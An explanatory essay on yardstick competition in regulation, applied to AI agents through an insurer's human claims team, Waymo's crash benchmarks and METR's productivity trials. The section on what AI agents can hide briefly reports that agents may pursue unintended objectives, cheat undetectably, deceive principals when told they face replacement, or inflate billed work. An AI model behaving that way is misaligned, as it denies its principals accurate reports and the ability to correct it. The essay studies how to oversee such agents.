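# Losing the human benchmark: yardstick competition and AI agents

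## What is yardstick competition?

Yardstick competition is a way of paying or judging an organisation by the performance of other organisations that do the same work, instead of by its own reported costs. Regulators use it mostly where customers cannot change supplier. A town has one water company and one electricity network, so a wasteful one cannot lose business to a rival. But a regulator can compare the town's water company with the next town's, as the water regulator in England and Wales does. Some health systems pay hospitals in a similar way.

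Until the 1970s, "yardstick competition" meant that a state-owned firm sold alongside private ones and its results served as the standard for theirs (Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard, *Yardstick competition*, 2000). The modern sense comes from Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), a short article on how to regulate local monopolies.

Shleifer and the economists who followed him had utilities and hospitals in mind. They had no reason to consider a line of work in which AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out work with little step-by-step direction, have replaced every team of people. Whoever pays for that work has no human-run unit left to compare the agents with. The theory is well established, but there seems to be no published work that applies it to AI agents by name, and applying it to them is inference.

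### The principal's problem

Suppose a regulator oversees a local water company. Economists call the regulator the principal, the person or body that wants work done and has to judge it. The company is the agent, who does the work. The company reports that supplying the town cost £1,000 this year. Perhaps the winter was hard, pipes burst, and the engineers did well to keep the cost that low. Or perhaps the winter was mild, £900 would have been enough, and nobody tried very hard. The company knows which of these happened, but the regulator can't tell from the reported cost.

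The agency loss is the gap between what the principal gets and what the same agent could have delivered at the lowest possible cost. It is £100 in the mild winter and zero in the hard winter, although the bill is the same in both.

Utility regulators traditionally dealt with this by paying whatever costs the firm reported, after some checking. *Regulatory Benchmarking* (Agrell and Bogetoft, 2017), a review of how energy regulators compare network companies, gives the payment as operating expenses, plus depreciation, plus a return on the capital the firm has invested. Under this formula, a firm that cuts its operating expenses loses the same amount in revenue, but it can increase its revenue by buying more equipment than it needs. The regulator can challenge unreasonable items one by one, but it then bears the burden of proof despite knowing less than the firm.

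The regulator could instead fix a price several years ahead and let the firm keep whatever it saves. That gives the firm a reason to cut costs, but the regulator has to predict the right price. If it guesses too high, customers overpay for years, and if it guesses too low, the firm may fail.

Instead of guessing, the principal can compare the agent's costs and results with those of a comparator, which is another unit doing similar work at the same time. The benchmark is the figure the principal derives from one or more comparators, or from past records.

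### Shleifer's model

Picture several identical water companies, each the only supplier in its own town and each selling 100 units a year. Every company starts with a cost of £10 a unit. It can bring that down to some lower figure c by spending money on better pumps or better management. Call the amount it must spend R(c), and suppose that

R(c) = 25(10 − c)².

Getting to £9 a unit then takes £25, getting to £8 takes £100, and getting to £7 takes £225. Each further £1 saving per unit costs more than the last.

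The full cost of supplying a town is the running cost plus this spending, or 100c + 25(10 − c)². Cutting the unit cost by £1 saves £100 over the year's 100 units, so further cuts are worthwhile until the extra spending on a small cut equals what it saves. This happens when 50(10 − c) = 100, or c = 8. Running costs are then £800 and the spending is £100, for a total of £900. Under cost reimbursement, a company gains nothing by cutting its costs, so its unit cost stays at £10 and the town pays £1,000.

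A regulator that knew the function R could work out the £8 for itself and pay accordingly. It does not know R, and the managers who have some idea of it have no reason to volunteer the information. What the regulator does have is everyone's accounts. Shleifer's scheme uses only those. As Canoy and colleagues describe it, the regulator builds a "shadow" firm for each company out of all the companies except that one. It sets the company's price equal to the average unit cost of the others. It also pays a lump sum, the transfer, equal to the others' average spending on cost reduction. Company i's profit is therefore

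profit = 100(p − cᵢ) + T − R(cᵢ),

where p is the others' average unit cost and T is their average spending. Neither p nor T contains anything that company i did. If it cuts its unit cost by a pound, its price stays where it was and it keeps the full £100. If it spends another £25 on pumps, the transfer stays where it was and the £25 comes out of its own pocket. So the company bears the whole cost of each improvement and keeps the whole benefit, and the cost that is best for it is the one that is best for the town.

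The table shows one company's position when all the others have settled at £8. Whatever it does, it receives £800 from sales and £100 from the transfer, a total income of £900.

| Unit cost the company chooses | Spending to get there | Running cost plus spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £0 | £1,000 | −£100 |
| £9 | £25 | £925 | −£25 |
| £8 | £100 | £900 | £0 |
| £7 | £225 | £925 | −£25 |
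| £6 | £400 | £1,000 | −£100 |

The incentive does not depend on the others having behaved well first. If every other company is still sitting at £10 and spending nothing, the price is £10, the transfer is zero and income is £1,000. A company that moves to £8 on its own makes £100. The next one has the same reason to move, and once they have all done so the price is £8, the transfer is £100 and nobody makes a profit or a loss. The customers end up with the saving. (Shleifer lets demand vary with the price, which complicates the algebra, but each firm still chooses the efficient level of cost reduction in equilibrium.)

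Including a company's own costs in the calculation of its price weakens its incentive to cut them. Suppose there are four companies and the regulator sets the price by averaging the unit costs of all four, while still basing the transfer on the other three. Each pound that a company cuts from its unit cost lowers its own price by 25p. It keeps only three quarters of the gain, so it stops cutting its unit cost at £8.50.

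Where lump-sum transfers are impossible, a regulator can combine both parts into one payment. In Agrell and Bogetoft's version, a firm's allowed revenue is the average total cost of the other firms over the same period, which here is £900. They note that a regulator could instead use the lowest cost among the other firms.

### What a comparison adds

If a hard winter adds £1 to every company's starting cost, each starts at £11 and can sensibly get down to £9 at best by spending £100, for a total of £1,000. The idle company's total in the mild year was also £1,000, so the regulator still can't tell from the total alone whether a company was idle or faced a hard winter. The other companies' costs let it distinguish the two cases. In the hard winter the others also report £1,000, so the payment rises to £1,000 and the company breaks even. In the mild winter the others report £900, so the idle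 company is £100 short.

The hard winter is a common shock, a change in difficulty or prices that affects all comparable units at once. Comparing the companies filters it out. The regulator does not have to forecast the shock or even notice it, because it sets Agrell and Bogetoft's yardstick payment only after the year ends. By then, any industry-wide rise in costs has raised the benchmark, and any technical progress has lowered it. But the comparison also filters out anything else the companies all share, including bad habits.

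One might think that rivalry does the work here, with managers spurred on by the wish to beat the next town. The general theory of incentives points elsewhere. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered a principal who sees an outcome x but not the agent's effort a. Luck also affects x. Paying the agent by results encourages effort, but it makes his income swing with luck, and if he dislikes risk the principal ends up paying for that too. When would some further signal y allow a better contract? Holmström's answer is that y has value if and only if it is informative about effort, given that the principal already knows x. In symbols, y is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

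f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because effort then appears only alongside x, and someone who has seen x learns nothing more about effort by looking at y.

His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in parts he maintains, and others in a part he cannot control. A principal who can find out which part failed can write a contract that is better for both, paying the repairman more when that part caused the breakdown. In insurance, by contrast, if precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the size of the loss carries no information about the precautions and should not affect what the policyholder pays.

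In Holmström's model, any informative signal has positive value, however noisy, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use. The result does not establish how large that value is, which is the key question when a comparator is expensive to maintain. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle may fail where economists cannot use their usual shortcut, which replaces the agent's full choice of effort with the condition that a small change in effort would not make the agent better off.

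In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) applied the idea to several agents at once and concluded, "Competition per se is worthless." Comparing agents is useful only for extracting information. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) distinguished two ways a signal can help. It may provide information directly about the agent's effort, as a supervisor's report does, or about the circumstances, which helps the principal work out how much of the result was luck. A comparator's result usually helps in the second way. For example, a neighbouring company's bill provides some information about the winter but none about how hard this company's engineers worked.

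This also answers an old objection from accounting, that managers should be judged only on what they control, and they don't control what their peers do. Holmström replies that a manager's own result already depends on things outside the manager's control. Adjusting it for a peer's result removes the effect of some of them.

The value of comparing two agents depends on how much of the noise in their results is shared. Suppose each agent's result is the sum of effort, a shock that both agents share, and the agent's own luck. If the shared shock has a variance of 9 and each agent's luck has a variance of 1, an agent's result judged alone has a variance of 10 that is unrelated to effort. Subtracting the other agent's result removes the shared shock and lowers this variance to 2. If the shared shock instead has a variance of 1 and each agent's luck has a variance of 9, subtraction raises the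 variance from 10 to 18 because it brings in the other agent's luck. Giving the other agent's result its best possible weight, about a tenth, would lower the variance only from 10 to 9.9. The other agent's result is still informative in Holmström's sense, but it is hardly worth using.

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys the research that built on these results. Pay that depends on beating one's peers suits agents whose results tend to rise and fall together, such as traders exposed to the same stock index or salespeople with similar customers in different districts. If the agents' results are unrelated, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. When one agent's bad luck tends to be another's good luck, it is usually better to reward them jointly.

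### The conditions

Shleifer first assumes that the companies are identical, but real companies differ. If one town is built on hills and pumping adds £1 to the cost of each unit there, a price based on its flat neighbours leaves an efficient company £100 short each year. Shleifer extends the scheme to firms that differ, so long as the differences are observable. The regulator estimates how much hills add to cost and raises that company's price accordingly. The regulator must be able to measure the difference, and it should be something the company cannot alter. Hills meet both conditions, but the age of the pumps is harder to correct for, because old pumps may be the result of bad luck or years of neglect. Canoy and colleagues list past investment among the things that regulators find difficult to correct for.

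The companies must also set their costs independently, since a group that agreed to leave costs high would be raising one another's prices.

Yardstick competition also requires a regulator that is willing to let companies fail. The company that stays at £10 while the others reach £8 loses £100, and the scheme works only because its managers expect that loss. If they think the regulator will step in with a grant to keep the water running, they are in effect back under cost reimbursement. Regulators find it hard to refuse such help because customers need water and power every day. Agrell and Bogetoft treat the conflict between competitive pressure and continuous service as a crucial question for yardsticks in electricity distribution. They add that a firm may be in trouble because of investments it made long before the scheme began, which makes letting it fail look unfair as well as risky.

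All of this assumes that the benchmark measures what the principal cares about. In the worked example, every unit of water is the same. When quality varies and the benchmark records only cost, a company can reach £8 by letting quality fall, and it will look the same as one that reached £8 by becoming more efficient. Canoy and colleagues list this among the main side effects of yardstick schemes. Another is that companies may invest less in anything that would also help the companies they are measured against.

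### Hospital payment by diagnosis group

Shleifer described his scheme as very similar to the way Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, had recently begun paying hospitals for inpatients. Medicare had previously reimbursed hospitals' costs. Under the new system, it sorted each admission into a diagnosis-related group, a class of cases that ought to need similar treatment, and paid a price for that group based on average costs across hospitals. A hospital that treated a hip fracture for less than the price kept the difference, and one that spent more absorbed the loss. The average covered so many hospitals that no single one could do much to change its own price. As hospitals found savings, the average fell and later payments fell with it, so taxpayers shared in the gain.

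In 2000, Canoy and colleagues judged from the data then available that the scheme had made hospitals more efficient, and that regulators had dealt with the risk to quality through separate rules. One would expect such rules to be needed, because the payment does not depend on how well the patient does.

The weakness of yardstick competition is that cases grouped as similar can differ in cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals are paid the average cost of $10,000 a case, and that half of all cases are mild and cost $7,000 while the other half are severe and cost $13,000. A hospital with the usual mixture breaks even. If other doctors send a hospital their hardest patients, so that four in five of its cases are severe, it spends $11,800 a case on average and loses $1,800. It looks inefficient in the accounts even though it wastes nothing. A hospital with the proportions reversed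 makes $1,800 a case and looks excellent, though it may be no better run. A hospital can also anticipate this and steer severe cases elsewhere, which improves its figures without reducing the cost of care.

Medicare's obvious remedy is to split the group in two by severity. This is Shleifer's correction for observable differences, and it works to the extent that the records show severity. But hospitals write the records, and the finer the groups, the more a hospital gains by describing a borderline patient as severe. And if the groups come to depend on which treatments the hospital chose, a hospital that gives more treatment gets paid more, which is close to the cost reimbursement Medicare had set out to replace.

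## What does a human-run unit reveal about AI agents?

Suppose an insurer pays a supplier whose AI agents settle car-insurance claims in most of the country, while a human team still settles them in one region. The insurer is the principal, and the regional team is a comparator. The supplier knows what the work required, but the insurer sees only the bill. The arrangement resembles Shleifer's group of water companies, with one company unlike the others. Extending his theory to AI agents is an inference, though, and some parts of it are easier to extend than others.

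Incentives are a harder problem than information. A water company cuts its costs because its owners keep the saving. An AI system owns nothing, so a payment rule can only influence the company that supplies it, which may or may not be able to change how the system behaves. For information, Holmström's test is that a signal is useful if the principal can learn anything from it about the agent's conduct. The insurer can apply that test without knowing what, if anything, an AI agent wants.

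### Informing and taking over

The regional team's costs help the insurer judge how hard the year's claims were, and so what the supplier of the AI agents should have charged. The team could also take the work back if the supplier went bankrupt or doubled its price.

To inform the insurer, the team has to settle real claims similar to the AI agents' in the same year and record what they cost. The team can be small, and a rival insurer's published costs would work just as well if the rival's claims were similar. To take the work back, the team has to be large or able to grow quickly, but it does not need to produce any figures. Trained claims handlers who spend the year on other work would protect the insurer against losing its supplier, but would not help it tell whether the supplier was overcharging.

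A credible threat to take the work back also limits the price. If people could settle every claim for £100 each, the supplier can't charge much more than that for long, even if the insurer never looks at a cost figure. This is ordinary competition between suppliers. Yardstick theory instead concerns how much the insurer can learn about the AI agents' bill from what the team's work cost.

### What AI agents can hide

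AI agents may have no agency loss to find. Most people dislike work and may do less of it when nobody is looking. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents have no such dislike. If developers could design the agents' rewards to prevent shirking, employers would not need to monitor them.

Hadfield and Koh don't expect it to be so simple. A developer trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes, but no set of rewards covers every situation the agent will meet, just as no employment contract covers everything an employee might do. Training makes the agent better at earning rewards, but the outcomes rewarded may not be exactly the ones the developer intended, and current systems are too opaque for anyone to check by looking inside. So although AI agents are optimisers, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They add that AI agents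 may be able to cheat in ways people can't detect.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why the principal, whoever delegates the work, can't see what an AI agent does. An agent built on a language model works from a limited amount of text, its context window, and the principal doesn't automatically see that text. The agent's behaviour also depends on a vast number of numerical parameters that nobody can yet translate into a plain account of what it will do. And when the agent explains a decision, it usually composes the explanation afterwards, while the reasoning that led to the decision stays hidden. Economists call this hidden action when the principal can't observe what the agent does, and hidden information when the agent has relevant information that the principal lacks.

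In the insurer's case, the hidden action might be mundane. An agent might read each file four times when once would do, with the supplier charging for every reading, or it might send simple claims through the most expensive model. The insurer would see neither on a bill that gives only a price per claim. It loses the same amount whether the cause is the agent's training or the supplier's pricing, but it has to find out which before it can fix the problem.

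No one knows how common this is in ordinary work. Hadfield and Koh's chapter sets out questions for economists and doesn't measure agency loss. Rauba and colleagues rely on other researchers' experiments. Several of these placed models in simulated conflicts, for instance by giving them information that they were about to be replaced. It is reasonable to conclude from these experiments that an AI agent could deceive the people it works for, but they can't be used to estimate the waste in an average insurance claim.

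Rauba and colleagues illustrate one remedy, payment by results, with a gold miner whose effort the owner can't see. If the miner works hard, he has a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 of gold; otherwise he has a one-third chance. In either case, he finds $500 of gold if he misses the larger find. On a flat wage he doesn't work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find he does, and the owner can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus. The bonus works because the miner wants the $100. Hadfield and Koh doubt that researchers know enough to say whether AI agents have such stable preferences, and they reject the idea that economists can simply relabel their models of people as models of AI agents. Comparing bills requires less knowledge of the agents, because the insurer doesn't need a theory of why their bill is higher than it has to be.

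### Two bills

Let θ (theta) be the lowest cost at which the AI agents could have settled this year's average claim. It is high in a year of complicated accidents and low in a year of scratched bumpers, and the insurer doesn't know it. Let s be the agency loss. Then

AI agents' bill = θ + s.

A bill of £90 a claim could mean that θ is £50 and s £40, or that θ is £90 and s nothing.

The regional team handles claims of the same kind, so the difficulty of the year affects its bill too:

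human-run unit's bill = θ + d + ε.

Here d is the gap in cost between people doing the work and AI agents doing it as cheaply as they can, and ε (epsilon) is noise, such as a run of awkward cases in that one region. Suppose the insurer knows that d is £50 and the AI agents charge £90. If the human team's bill is £100, θ is probably near £50, and the AI agents have overcharged by about £40. If the team's bill is £140, it was a hard year and the AI agents' bill is about right. The AI agents are cheaper than the people in both cases, so the insurer can't detect the overcharge just by checking which is cheaper.

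How confident can it be? Suppose that, before seeing the team's bill, the insurer would have put θ at £50 with a standard deviation of £30, and that the noise has a standard deviation of £10. Both follow the usual bell curve. Suppose also that the insurer has no prior idea of how large s is, so the AI agents' bill alone teaches it nothing about θ. (This ignores the fact that s can't be negative.) Since s is whatever is left of a known bill after subtracting θ, the insurer is exactly as uncertain about s as it is about θ. To combine two independent pieces of evidence about θ, one adds their precisions, meaning one divided by the variance:

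1/30² + 1/10² = 1/900 + 1/100 = 1/90.

The new variance is 90, and its square root is about 9.5. The team's bill has cut the insurer's uncertainty about the overcharge from £30 to about £9.50.

This works because the insurer knows d. If it is uncertain about d by £25, the variance of the noise rises from 100 to 100 + 625 = 725, and by the same calculation the insurer is uncertain about s by £20. The table assumes that the AI agents charge £90 and that the human-run units' average bill is £100.

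| What the insurer has | Uncertainty about s | Chance that the work really did cost £90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No human-run unit | £30 | 9% |
| One unit, d known | £9.50 | less than 0.01% |
| One unit, d uncertain by £25 | £20 | 2% |
| Four units, d uncertain by £25 | £19.40 | 2% |
| One unit, d uncertain by £100 | £28.70 | 8% |

With no comparator, an insurer that accused the supplier of overcharging would run a 9% risk of being wrong, and the supplier could reasonably blame a bad year. That excuse is no longer believable when there is one human-run unit for comparison and the gap is known.

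Adding three teams tells the insurer almost nothing more when the main uncertainty is d, how much cheaper AI agents ought to be than people. Averaging over several teams removes their separate bad luck, but it doesn't help the insurer learn d. With d uncertain by £25, even an unlimited number of teams would leave an uncertainty of about £19.20. The insurer would do better to spend the money for extra teams on learning d.

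The gap is likely to become harder to estimate as people and AI agents work in increasingly different ways. A rise in wages makes people more expensive but doesn't change the cost of computing. A new kind of claim form might confuse the AI agents but hardly slow the people down. As fewer shocks affect both sides, the insurer moves towards the last row of the table, where the team's bill is of very little use.

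### Waste in the human-run unit

Human-run units have agency losses too. Suppose the regional team becomes slack and its bill rises from £100 to £115. An insurer that doesn't know this will attribute most of the increase to a hard year, raise its estimate of θ by £13.50, and underestimate the AI agents' overcharge by the same amount. Constant waste doesn't distort the estimate if the insurer has already counted it in d.

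It also matters who runs the team. If the AI supplier does, it can make its agents look better by letting the team's costs rise, which breaks the theory's condition that the units set their costs independently. Team members, by contrast, may expect to lose their jobs unless their costs look low. They may then put off training or pass the hardest claims to someone else, and the insurer will wrongly suspect that it is being overcharged for the AI agents.

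The insurer also has to learn d. The natural way is to run both methods side by side for a year and take the difference between the bills. Suppose the people charge £100 and the AI agents charge £60, so the insurer records a gap of £40. If the AI agents could have done the work for £50, the true gap is £50, and the insurer has built a £10 agency loss into its yardstick. From then on it can detect only a loss above £10. To get d right, it needs at least one year in which it knows by some other means, perhaps a close audit, that the AI agents' bill was near the lowest possible.

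### A human benchmark is a ceiling

Even a perfectly run and perfectly measured human team may provide little help if AI agents keep getting cheaper. Suppose the human team's cost stays at £100 a claim for three years, while technical progress cuts the lowest possible cost of using AI agents from £50 to £25 and then to £12. The supplier passes on some of the saving and keeps or wastes the rest.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
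|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run unit's cost | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Lowest possible cost with AI agents | £50 | £25 | £12 |
| AI agents' bill | £60 | £50 | £45 |
| Saving against the human-run unit | £40 | £50 | £55 |
| Agency loss | £10 | £25 | £33 |

An insurer that compares the bill with human cost sees a saving that grows every year, even as the agency loss rises from a sixth of the bill to nearly three quarters. The insurer will also miss this rise with the two-bill model if it still believes that d is £50, because it will put θ at £50 each year and estimate the loss at £10, then zero, then minus £5.

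What the insurer can safely conclude is a bound. If AI agents at their best cost no more than people do, then θ is at most the human cost, and

s ≥ AI agents' bill − human-run unit's bill.

If the AI agents had charged £120, the insurer would know that at least £20 of it was unnecessary. At £60 the formula gives s ≥ −£40, which adds nothing, because the insurer already knew that the loss was not negative. So the human benchmark is a ceiling on what the AI agents' work should cost. It is useful because it protects the insurer from paying more than it did before it had AI agents, but it doesn't show how far below the ceiling the bill should be. The more AI agents outperform people, the more waste a bill below the ceiling can contain.

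### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its cars' crashes per million miles without a human driver, alongside a benchmark for human drivers. A crash rate is a result rather than a cost, but it can take the place of the bill. θ is then the crash rate of the safest possible driverless car on those roads, and s is the extra crashes per million miles that better engineering would have prevented.

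By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death occurred at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21, which Waymo reports as a 95% reduction. The figures for crashes with any reported injury are as follows.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
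| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own figures show its cars doing slightly worse in San Francisco than in Phoenix. But human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so Waymo's San Francisco record is better after adjusting for the difficulty of the streets. The human benchmark allows for this adjustment, just as neighbouring towns' bills make it possible to adjust for a hard winter.

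Waymo has to adjust human crash data to make it comparable with its own. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes on the human side would cut the benchmark by nearly half. According to Waymo (2025), since October 2024 the company has also weighted the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts.

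People also fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, by a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark for all locations would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

All of this is Waymo's own analysis, although it uses peer-reviewed methods and public data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used a different method, with support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. They read the official reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a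 human driver, which is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval roughly 60% to 75%). The study is a preprint, the judgements are subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo. Still, two quite different methods both give much lower crash rates for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

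They agree less well about individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two relevant crashes. For injury crashes alone in San Francisco, their figures imply a reduction of about 76%, against Waymo's 90%, and their human injury rate is about 1.3 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The two cover different periods, but most of the difference probably comes from how they define the comparator. Teoh and colleagues took the whole urban area, including Oakland, and used police records without adjustment. Waymo gave more weight to the streets its taxis use and added an estimate of unreported injuries. In the two-bill model, this is a large uncertainty about d. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is large enough to remain clear despite it, but an advantage of 10% or 20% would not be.

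Some of the gap arises because Waymo cars are often empty, not because they drive better. Of the 64 Waymo cars in those crashes, 31 had nobody inside, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Of the crashes involving empty Waymo cars, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Waymo points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag fired are also down by 82%. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

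A comparison can also become impossible even when people and automated cars keep driving as before. In June 2025 the US federal regulator changed which minor crashes the operators of automated cars must report. It kept a lower threshold for some types of crash than for others, and no data on human drivers follow the same rule. Waymo therefore stopped comparing its overall crash rate, which counts crashes of every severity, with the human rate. Other companies may have no crash rate to compare, because the United States doesn't require operators to report their mileage and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), instead compares their mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. It can therefore cover every company that files crash reports, but it can't establish whether any of them crashes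 more or less often than people do.

Waymo's benchmark is also a ceiling. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than people do isn't enough to make a driverless car safe, because the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Such driving is an agency loss of the human-run unit, and a driverless car can beat the benchmark by a wide margin and still have crashes it should have avoided. Some of Waymo's research uses a stricter standard, an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but Waymo can't turn this into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

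The types of crash are a better guide to what is avoidable than the human total. In two-car collisions where one car runs into the back of another, Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only about 40% less often. They ran into another car twice and were hit 13 times. At least some of Waymo's remaining crashes are therefore due to other people's driving, and better software can prevent only some of those.

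Human-driven cars are also becoming more automated. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with two human benchmarks. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes this newer group as capturing modern driver assistance. The rounded figures imply that the newer cars had roughly a seventh fewer property damage claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall.

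That makes the newer cars a more demanding benchmark, but a less purely human one. The improvement might come from automatic braking, stronger bodywork, or the kind of person who buys a new car, and the claims figures don't separate these causes. If driver assistance becomes universal, no large group of unassisted drivers will be left to compare with. A weakness shared by driver-assistance and self-driving software could then raise both crash rates without appearing in the difference between them.

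## Are human-run comparators disappearing?

An insurer that keeps a team of human claims handlers in one region can lose it as a comparator in four ways. It might close the team because AI agents are cheaper, which is the only one of the four changes that would show up in staff numbers. The team might start using AI agents itself. Its members might still settle some claims by hand but get worse at it for lack of practice. Or the insurer might send the team only the unusual claims that AI agents can't settle, which cost far more than ordinary ones and make a poor comparison.

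Much of the evidence is about AI assistance, where a person runs the work and uses AI for parts of it, not work run by AI agents. A claims handler who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter still belongs to a human-run unit, but one who passes whole claims to an AI agent and glances at the results does not. The payroll looks the same in both cases.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

Researchers have tried hardest in software to keep people working without AI for comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve.

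Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The 246 jobs averaged about two hours, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude models. The jobs without AI served as the comparator. Because the developers described every job before the coin flip, the two groups of jobs should have been about equally hard.

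The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The jobs instead took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. If METR had relied on their impressions, it would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warned that several of these were specific to the setting, so AI might well help other programmers or improve enough to help these developers.

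METR began a larger trial of the same kind in August 2025, with newer tools. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer considered its data reliable. The trial had collected data from 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial. The table gives the raw estimates from METR (2026), where a negative number means that AI saved time.

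| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the raw data are compatible with AI having no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because the comparison with unassisted work had become unfair.

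Some developers wouldn't join METR's study because random assignment would have made them do about half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

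Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 9.5 hours each and the other three to 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 72.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer keeps the three tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the total for the remaining seven falls from 70 hours to 66.5, and the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

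The trial had other problems, which METR judged less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The quality of the finished code sometimes differed between the two conditions. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

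The developers may also have been reluctant because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay probably contributed. The trial can't separate the two, because the tools improved and the pay fell at the same time. A trial with the new tools at the old rate would have helped. If the pay cut was the main cause, programmers will still work by hand but charge more for it.

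METR also says that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, although the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI. The participants were free to refuse, whereas an insurer can tell its employees to settle claims by hand and can choose the claims itself. METR's experience is therefore better evidence that people dislike giving up AI than that an employer could not keep a human-run unit.

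### METR's alternatives

METR listed six ways to continue, three of which would keep some people working without AI. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. It could set a fixed task for everyone, so that nobody could hold back the best tasks. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, though this would probably put off more people and make small effects harder to detect. The other three options were to observe developers' ordinary work, send out questionnaires, and test AI agents on their own.

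METR's other studies of the question in 2026 have mostly not included people working without AI. In February, a week before the announcement about the trial, METR published a note that used 5,305 records of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for an upper limit on how much time such agents save.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast. When they were asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. Both results can be right, because the survey asked different people a different question. But METR gives reasons to distrust the survey answers, including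 that the developers in the trial had greatly overestimated what AI had done for them. METR's own staff, who knew about that overestimate, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and partly because employers, not workers, capture the value AI adds at work. But it expects that randomised trials may become more expensive as working without AI takes relatively more effort.

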